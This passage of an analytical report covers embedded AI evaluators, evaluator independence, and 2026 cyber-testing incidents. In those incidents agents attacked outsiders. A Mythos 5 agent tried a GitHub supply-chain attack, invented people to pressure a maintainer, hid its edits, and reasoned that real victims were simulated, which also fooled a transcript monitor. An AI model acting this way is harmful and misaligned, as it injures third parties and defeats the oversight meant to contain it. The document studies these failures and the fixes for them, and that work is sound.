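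Apollo Research has the biggest announced team, with six people for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks from early December. Its access to the models is not far above black-box level, but it will see a good deal of internal information, including documents setting out OpenAI's case that its models are safe. Charnock and colleagues' three levels don't fit this kind of arrangement well, because each higher level combines more access to the model with more information about the company.

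Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but an assessment written mainly for the company gives outsiders less information.

OpenAI had still not kept Altman's September promise in November. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but the accord commits the company to much less than Altman promised. OpenAI may still keep the promise, because it calls this a first phase and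 Transluce expects to return early in 2027 with broader and deeper access.

Mowshowitz is still glad that the agreements exist, since OpenAI signed them voluntarily and he thinks the evaluators are well chosen. That seems fair, because six people can learn far more in four months than in a week, even if OpenAI chooses which documents they read.

### METR's October review

A review METR published on 20 October shows how much a company's choice of evidence matters. Anthropic publishes an assessment of the dangers from its own models every few months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody gave them.

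Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe, undetected misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It admits that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and might recognise tests more often.

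Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed to the review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements, so they did not have employee-like access. They relied only on the internal version of the report, which contains material that the public version leaves out. This meant they could check whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusions, but not whether the report described that evidence fully and accurately.

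The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on some examples in the internal version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

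An outsider with only the public version would have missed those examples and might have trusted the monitoring more. If Anthropic's models are safe chiefly because they can't yet do much harm unnoticed, the case for their safety will weaken as they become more capable, and the company will have to rely more on the safeguards and training that METR found less persuasive.

The embedded METR team has since looked at a different risk, that AI could speed up AI research to a dangerous degree, and this time it also saw extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Some questions remained open despite the deeper access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration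 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators can also ask employees about things nobody has written down. Сизов reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. This works only if employees believe they can speak without getting into trouble.

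On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its investigation found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

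The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that the company's stated objection was to the way of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher may have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the three shared and what the rules were at the time. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings expose the dangers of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral, but the point doesn't depend on whether these three broke a rule, because when an employee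 and a company disagree about what an evaluator may be told, the company decides and can dismiss the employee.

Whichever account is right, other staff may well tell evaluators less as a result, and the evaluators might never find out what they missed. An engineer who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and doesn't know what staff are allowed to share, has good reason to share less than the rules permit.

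OpenAI's November agreements include rules on discussions with employees. Under the Apollo Research agreement, evaluators can't publish something an employee told them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. But they may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This protects the company against a careless or mistaken remark but does little for the employee who made it. Staff need something closer to the safe harbor that companies offer bug hunters, with a written list of what they may share with evaluators without asking and a promise not to punish honest mistakes.

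### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. Some critics think the current evaluators don't meet a standard like this.

The bluntest critic is the blogger SE Gyges. In September, after Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he had in mind, SE Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. SE Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". To SE Gyges, the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

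METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. By that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw.

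METR has a fairly strong reply to concerns about financial dependence. In August it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need the fees it turns down. But it uses the companies' free tokens for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If Anthropic cut them off, METR could presumably buy some of what it lost, so this reliance is a mild form of the operational dependence that Anthropic says evaluators should avoid.

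The concern about social ties is harder to answer. Disclosure helps readers allow for them, and METR has published conclusions critical of Anthropic. It called the company's evidence far from adequate and thought its models might have crossed a warning threshold. But a friendly reviewer may go easy on a company without noticing, and a few critical findings can't rule that out.

An evaluator from outside this social circle might have other conflicts. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and each expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a commercial interest in the success of the products it will assess. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned the offer down.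 The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but it could receive another offer.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would ease the worry about friendship, since a second team with no ties to the company could run them again and compare the results.

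SE Gyges's point about staffing is well supported. When Anthropic looked for further break-ins by Claude, it searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first automated pass flagged 9.2 million of them. If METR's six people each read one flagged transcript a minute for eight hours a day, they would need almost 13 years of working days. Anthropic had Claude review them instead. Any evaluator will have to do something similar, and one who relies on Anthropic's own tools will be using the same model they are investigating.

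The hardest objection to answer is that invited evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. A bank can't send its supervisors away, and their agency can order it to change what it does. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic by invitation. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce comes closest to offering an appeal. Transluce can take access disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and must give the committee its complete findings. That is better than arguing with the managers whose work is under review, but the committee is still part of OpenAI.

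Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. A company that ended its evaluators' access would therefore attract unwelcome attention, particularly after publicly promising that access. For now, most of the evaluators' power comes from the threat of such publicity. If Anthropic ignored a warning from METR, METR could publicise the warning or withdraw, but it could not stop a release.

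## Who is responsible when a model under test acts on other people's systems?

An agreement between a developer and an evaluator binds only those two parties, but an agent with an internet connection can reach almost anyone's systems. By the end of July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Irregular, a security firm that tests unreleased models for several developers, both knew that agents in their tests had attacked third parties. These cases were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's internal tests.

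### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all, according to its *Incident Report*. Each agent had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a "flag", a piece of protected data that proves the attack worked. The prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope (OpenAI, 2026, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*).

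The Institute gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. Testing without these filters matters because an attacker may find a way past them. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of the Institute's systems, but nothing similar protected the public.

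UK AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions, meaning actions that the test's design did not permit, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that took out-of-scope actions in 10% of runs would have a 39% chance of taking none in nine runs.

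Mythos 5's 21% rate is also unreliable because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used those accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

Most of the actions were part of one sustained attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches targets by corrupting software they rely on. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used accounts in their names to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It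 also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. It registered accounts with outside providers and made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, though the set-up didn't work.

UK AISI found no real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in an isolated environment. But the Institute admits that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. Even a failed attack took up the time of volunteers who had not agreed to take part in a government test.

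### Detection, notification and causes

The out-of-scope behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July the Institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But detection had taken up to three days and involved some luck. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and without that unusual traffic the general monitoring might have missed the behaviour for longer.

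Before publishing its account on 4 August, the Institute told GitHub about the incident, and GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users involved. The Institute also contacted other affected parties and asked METR to carry out an independent review. OpenAI learned of its model's part on 3 August, six days after the alert.

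UK AISI gives four main causes:

- The agents were persistent, and kept looking for new routes to a difficult goal.
- The task was hard, and mistakes in the prompt sometimes led agents to believe that it had no permitted solution. Some agents misbehaved even when they had the right instructions.
- The internet connection was open, and the Institute had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.
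- Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, or not to manipulate people.

Only the persistence came from the models, and the Institute controlled the other factors. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

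### Would clearer instructions have stopped the agents?

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* puts "unprompted" in quotation marks, and some caution about the word is justified. The Institute had told the agents to attack something. It had not told them to involve real people, but it also hadn't made clear enough that they shouldn't.

Its researchers later tested how much that omission mattered (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, an agent periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the agent continue in a simulation, where a separate program with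 no internet access made up the responses to its commands. In other trials, they asked the model whether the attack was in scope.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

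Mythos 5 often wrote, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task. In many of its attacking runs, Mythos 5 didn't mention possible harm at all. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

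Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it noticed that it was in an alignment test. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than the company's earlier models.

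Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the 3-in-25 result may overstate the danger, since evaluators would normally put such a ban in the prompt and not in a summary. The ban also stopped most of the attacks. But ignoring a written ban 12% of the time would be unacceptable in a human penetration tester, and an evaluator may run an agent hundreds of times.

### Irregular's fictional company

Irregular's test simulated a malicious employee trying to get at sensitive data in a medium-sized company's database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers made up the company's name and believed no real company used it. But the name matched a little-known real domain that their check had missed. The models' instructions contained the name and the internal addresses of the simulated target.

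The models should not have been able to reach the real domain, but a mistake had left the internet connection open. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real website. They exploited its weaknesses, extracted credentials and got into a live production database. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

Several developers' models were involved. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and says that one of its customers made the first public disclosure on 30 July. Anthropic announced the first three of Claude's break-ins that same day, so these were almost certainly part of the same incident. Anthropic says that all four break-ins, including the one from January, happened in tests built by a single partner.

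OpenAI and Irregular broadly agree about what happened but emphasise different things. OpenAI stresses that Irregular's environment was misconfigured and that the models had been told they had no internet access. On this account, a model followed its instructions and mistook a real site for part of the exercise. Irregular also says that the models were mistaken, but adds that they had the correct internal addresses and targeted the real domain without being told to.

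Irregular admits human error in choosing the name. But it promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings", which suggests that it doesn't consider itself solely responsible. It also defends controlled internet access as sometimes critical to a realistic test. That is reasonable in general, but it is a weak defence here because OpenAI says the test was supposed to be isolated.

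The two firms also describe the credentials differently. OpenAI says its model found and used credentials for the site it had attacked, while Irregular describes a model that ended up on a second site with a similar name and found credentials posted there publicly. The two accounts could describe different runs. Both firms have reputations to protect, and an outsider would need the transcripts to resolve the difference.

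### Whose permission was missing?

The developers could let the evaluators run the models with the filters off, and the evaluators could allow attacks on their own simulated networks. But neither had the authority to permit an attack on a volunteer's software project or a stranger's website. The sheriff in the Iowa courthouse case made the same objection, that permission had come from someone who had no authority to give it.

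The authorisation failed differently in each case. UK AISI had a correct boundary, which OpenAI describes as the edge of the simulated range, and everything beyond it was off limits. But the boundary was largely unenforced, since the agents had a working connection to the outside world and incomplete instructions about using it. Irregular's target list contained an error, because one name on it also belonged to somebody else.

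Penetration testers guard against Irregular's kind of error by checking who owns each address before they start. Irregular checked when it designed the test, but people register new domains constantly, so it now recommends checking again before every run. An evaluator could also buy the domain it wants to use, which costs a few dollars a year and guarantees that no stranger owns it. Nobody can register a domain with a permanently reserved ending, such as ".test", but a model might recognise such a domain as artificial.

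### Can a tester commit a crime through an agent?

Computer crime laws are written for people who choose to break in. A tester who starts an agent does make a computer act, but whether she commits an offence under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act also depends on what she intended and knew. She need not have had a particular target in mind. The Institute's staff meant their agents to enter the Institute's own range, so on an ordinary reading they committed no section 1 offence, even though a person who did what the agent did might well have.

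Recklessness about damage is enough for the more serious British offences, which apply to people who cause an act as well as those who do it directly. But the person must still know that the act was unauthorised. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a similar gap, because being careless about which systems an agent might access is not the same as accessing them intentionally.

Nobody can prosecute the agent, since the law doesn't treat it as a person. Järviniemi and colleagues' results make this gap troubling. If a human employee said that a target was real and out of bounds and then attacked it anyway, a prosecutor could use the statement as strong evidence of what the employee knew. When a model gives the same answer, it is evidence of what the tester knew only if she had read it.

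The law's knowledge requirement creates a bad incentive, because monitoring a test more closely could increase a tester's exposure to prosecution. A tester who watches live as her agent attacks a stranger's system and lets it continue has the required knowledge, while one who checks the logs a week later doesn't. English courts can limit the advantage of not looking by treating people who deliberately avoid finding something out as if they knew it. But this probably wouldn't apply to a tester who merely never got round to building a monitor.

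Repeating a test after an incident is riskier. Suppose an evaluator ran the Institute's July test again without changing anything. If each run had a 21% chance of an out-of-scope action, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one in 43 runs would be

1 − 0.79⁴³ ≈ 99.996%

English juries may infer that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. A prosecutor could argue that the evaluator knew some agent would attack a stranger and went ahead anyway. The argument would be much weaker for Irregular's test because, at a rate of one break-in per 10,000 runs, even 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of producing another.

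In the United States, the Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith researchers might protect evaluators, but it requires them to design their work to avoid harm. A test with open internet access and no live monitoring fits that requirement poorly. In July an evaluator could have defended such a test as common practice in the field, which is how UK AISI describes its own settings. That defence is less convincing now that several evaluators and developers have published accounts of what went wrong.

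### Could the victims sue?

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the tester failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused her a loss the law recognises. She doesn't need to prove that the tester intended the harm.

The harm was fairly foreseeable. *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, an earlier paper from Irregular, warned that an agent could itself act as an attacker as well as being a tool that attackers exploit. UK AISI reported on 21 July, four days before the trouble started, that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Neither organisation predicted that an agent would invent people to pressure a volunteer, but their warnings made it unsafe to assume that agents would stay within the intended task.

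It is harder to prove a loss that the law of negligence will compensate. British and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, so a maintainer who wasted an afternoon dealing with fake accounts would probably recover nothing. The owner of the website in Irregular's test might be able to claim more, for instance if the break-in damaged data or exposed customers' details.

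The evaluator should be the first to answer to a victim, because it controls the model's connection to outside systems and can cut it. The developer should share the cost if it approved an open connection, or if it knew about the model's dangerous behaviour and didn't tell the evaluator. A victim shouldn't have to work out who made the mistake before getting any help. The developer and the evaluator can divide the cost by contract, as penetration testers and their clients do. If the evaluator is a small nonprofit, a promise from the developer to cover claims may be the only realistic way to compensate victims.

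OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets stop conditions. In effect, these would be rules between the developer and the evaluator. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the British government would also explore legal protection, through changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight. The government's stated concern is essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so the changes wouldn't obviously help a volunteer programmer.

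### What evaluators and developers have changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around 1 October. By then, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made the three changes it promised in August, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. The new approach also calls for checks that the intended route to a solution works, since an impossible task may lead agents to try forbidden routes.

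WDEZ reports that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its internal ones. Its new controls include explicit instructions about the limits of each test and technical checks that the environment is isolated, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Automated monitoring looks for attempts to leave the environment, and the system can end a test before an unauthorised action takes effect. An isolation check would have caught Irregular's mistake, because the environment wasn't isolated at all. Confirming that a machine can't load a public website takes only a few seconds.

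Irregular promised more manual review of what models do during tests, an internal team to challenge its assumptions, and an open white paper on running cyber evaluations safely. OpenAI said it would take part in the white paper.

### The American and Australian guidance

In October 2026 the American agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The document uses the Trump administration's term for these systems, "super intelligence".

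The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident but didn't. If an attacker's hidden instructions cause the behaviour, the guidance treats it as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. UK AISI's case clearly fits. Irregular's case is less clear, because the models were arguably instructed to attack a company with that name. But it probably counts, since the guidance lists exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error" as an example of a control incident.

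The Institute's July test compares with the ten practices like this:

| Stage | Practices | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. An organisation and staff ready to respond | Open internet, and no instructions on how to use it |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | General monitoring raised the alarm after up to three days |
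| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting the activity down | All runs ended within an hour of the alert, and staff reviewed the full set |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before resuming | Most testing resumed about two months later, after changes |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | The Institute, itself a government body, told GitHub and others, and published within a week |

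The Institute did most things right once the alarm went off, and its worst mistakes came earlier.

Several of the agencies' detailed recommendations on preparation would have made a difference. They want evaluators to limit network access, if possible to an allowlist (the only addresses an agent may contact), and to route the traffic through a monitored gateway. They recommend single-use machines and limits on communication between agents, which would have made it harder for later agents to pick up the accounts an earlier one left. They also single out channels through which an agent could copy model weights, an obvious precaution for anyone testing self-replication.

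Another recommendation is to give affected outsiders a way to report an incident. The maintainer on GitHub could not have known that the people pressing him were part of a government test. He also could not have known whom to call about it, whereas a penetration tester's client has a phone number for reporting problems.

Australia published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It covers tests of cyber capabilities, explicitly including those with safeguards reduced or disabled, and is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also recommends giving the agent credentials that expire quickly and testing the emergency shutdown procedure. An untested procedure may fail when an agent is already attacking someone.

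The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The American practices are consistent with this because they include clear instructions as one control among many. The Institute's experiment supports both, because an explicit ban prevented most attacks but not all. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

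### Monitoring an agent that is supposed to attack

In a cyber evaluation, the model is supposed to do things that would be suspicious in an ordinary company, such as scanning the network for weaknesses. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of a model's legitimate attacks as problems, and there are too many logs for people to read them all.

Real incidents are rare, which makes this worse. If one run in 10,000 involves a break-in, a monitor that catches every break-in but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary runs will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. An evaluator who has to deliver results in 48 to 72 hours, which Irregular describes as typical, will struggle to investigate every alarm.

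A monitor can also read a model's reasoning, but the reasoning may mislead it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified. If a model writes that a real person is a fictional character, a monitor that accepts this claim will not flag the model's actions towards that person.

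A network control can block every connection to systems outside the test range and end the run after the first attempt. This is a good stop condition because it is easy to automate and nobody has to work out what the agent intends. It would have prevented the break-ins in Irregular's test. The false alarms would mostly be failed downloads, which are quick to check.

The UK AISI case is harder because any sensible allowlist for a test that needs outside tools would include GitHub, which hosts many of them and is also where the supply-chain attack happened. So the evaluator needs to control what the agent can do on a site as well as which sites it can reach, for instance by allowing downloads but blocking new accounts, messages and code submissions. Even that isn't perfect, since an attacker can sometimes hide an attack or stolen data in a request to read a page.

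### What tighter containment costs

Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate how dangerous a model is. An evaluator might then tell a developer that a model can't run a cyber campaign when it had only failed to download a common tool. Releasing that model could harm far more people than the test would have. The evaluator can choose among several compromises:

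| Connection | What the test keeps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Everything a human attacker could use | Agents may act against anyone |
| Read-only access to approved sites | Current tools and information | Some attacks and leaks can still get through |
| Local copies of tools and websites | Whatever the evaluator thought to copy | The model may fail for lack of something missing |
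| A simulated internet | Fake people and companies to attack | The model may recognise the simulation |

For most capability tests, local copies or read-only access should be enough. If a model needs something that isn't there, the evaluator can see the failed request in the logs, add the missing tool and run the test again. That takes time, so the developer has to allow more than 72 hours.

Switching the cyber classifiers back on would be a poor compromise, because they would block much of the test and the result would show how well the classifiers work. UK AISI still runs its hardest tests without them. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models had solved the institute's most difficult cyber range in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled. Nobody had planted a way into that range, so the models had to find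 their own. A model that can do that may also find a hole in its container that the evaluator doesn't know about, so the container needs more than one layer.

Containment is a bigger problem for propensity tests because the setting has to convince the model. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it recognised their simulation too often. The July incident is in some ways better evidence than any simulation because the people were real, but no one could justify deliberately causing more incidents like it.

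Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 also wrote this when real people were involved.

### Can small research groups meet these standards?

A small group can afford the most important precautions. A firewall that blocks everything by default costs nothing. Rented machines are easy to delete after each run, and a timer can shut them down if the researcher is asleep. UK AISI publishes free software, including tools for isolating agents and analysing transcripts. Palisade's agents fetched model weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. An allowlist of approved sites would have stopped them or at least revealed the attempt.

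Other recommendations assume a large organisation. Most academic groups, let alone a hobbyist, can't run drills, hire independent auditors or keep staff on call at all hours. The Institute needed several teams, help from the National Cyber Security Centre and about two months to complete the first phase of its changes. A two-person nonprofit that had to stop work for two months might run out of money.

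The standard should depend on the harm a test could do to third parties, not on who runs it. If the agent has no route to the internet, a test run by a small group with a good firewall and a tested way to stop the run is safe enough for most purposes. If a test needs a capable model with its safeguards off and a live connection, the evaluator should have real-time monitoring and someone able to cut the connection at any moment. A group that can't provide both shouldn't run that test.

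Developers can enforce such a rule for their closed models by refusing to switch off the filters, but they can't for open-weight models, and the American guidance is voluntary. Refusing small groups altogether would also leave dangerous testing to governments and to firms that developers pay. It would be better if UK AISI, or a university with a strong security department, let smaller groups run their experiments inside its range, with the host responsible for containment.

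## Whom should a researcher tell about a finding, and how fast?

When agents in the UK AI Security Institute's July test attacked outsiders, the Institute had a security team to stop them and government contacts to help with the aftermath. Even so, OpenAI did not hear about its model's part until six days after the alert. A researcher working alone has to decide whether to tell the developer, its competitors, a government or the public, and in what order.

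Computer security researchers customarily follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The delay keeps the flaw from attackers while users are unprotected. The prospect of publication makes the report hard for the software's maker to ignore.

### How a vulnerability report travels

Someone who finds a security flaw in software reports it privately to the vendor, with steps to reproduce it. The vendor acknowledges the report and triages it, which means checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. Its engineers then write and test a fix. The flaw also gets an identifier in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can confirm they are talking about the same flaw. Log4Shell, for instance, is CVE-2021-44228. The vendor and the finder then publish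 details of the flaw, ideally on the day the fix comes out.

Two international standards describe the vendor's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the vendor's dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor investigates and fixes the problem between those two steps.

If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several vendors, the finder can ask a coordinator for help, such as the long-established CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff try to verify a report before they contact the vendor, and they turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack time, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. Either the vendor or the coordinator can file the CVE record. The US government's National Vulnerability Database then adds its own entry,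 which anyone who runs the software can look up.

CERT/CC also advises finders to consider the legal effect of any non-disclosure agreement before they report. This is good advice for anyone reporting through a bug bounty, since its terms may stop them from telling anyone else, including a coordinator.

### Deadlines

Without a deadline, a vendor has little reason to fix a flaw quickly. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established technical standard. In practice, the 45 days start when CERT/CC first tries to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't delay publication by not replying.

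Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero also posts a short public notice within about a week of each report, naming the vendor, product, report date and deadline. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed several flaws in Apple's software, reported on 30 October and due for disclosure on 28 January.

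Such a notice could work well for AI findings because the public would learn that a developer had received a report, while attackers would learn almost nothing. It would need careful wording, though, because a line naming a popular model next to the word "self-replication" would alarm people and make the news within a day, unlike a line naming a macOS component.

### Where the fit with AI fails

An engineer can check a software patch by rerunning the original demonstration, but a retrained model may still copy itself, only less often. The company and the researcher may therefore disagree about whether the flaw has been fixed, so "publish after the fix" is a poor rule on its own.

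Identifying the vendor is also harder. Developers train their models by similar methods on similar data, so a flaw in one model often turns up in others. If the researcher tells only one company, the others won't know about the flaw, but each additional company she tells could leak it. Companies that build products on the model may also need to be told, and she may have no way of knowing who they are.

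The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but nobody can recall the old one from the thousands of private machines that hold it. Some people never update ordinary software either, but most of them would be safer if they did, whereas someone who wants an agent that replicates has a good reason to keep the old model. Delaying publication of a finding about an open-weight model therefore mostly gives other people time to prepare, because existing copies won't be fixed.

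CVE numbers are hard to apply to a model's behaviour because each one refers to a particular fault in a particular product. If one researcher sees an agent copy itself while cleaning up files, and another sees the same model do so while managing a website, the developer may not know whether they have found one tendency or two.

The private first message and the fixed date still make sense for AI, the date especially, since a fix may never come.

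### A standard report for AI flaws

"In House Evaluation Is Not Enough", a 2025 paper, proposes a version of coordinated disclosure for AI. Its 34 authors have backgrounds in machine learning, law, security and policy. Longpre and Appel summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Shayne Longpre also led the 2024 proposal for two safe harbors. The 2025 paper deals with what happens once a researcher has a finding to report.

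Longpre told an audience of researchers in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that people who find a flaw in an AI model tend to email one company, post it on social media before somebody else does, or keep quiet because they don't know where to send it.

The paper's first remedy is a standard form, the AI Flaw Report. It asks for:

- the system tested
- timestamps
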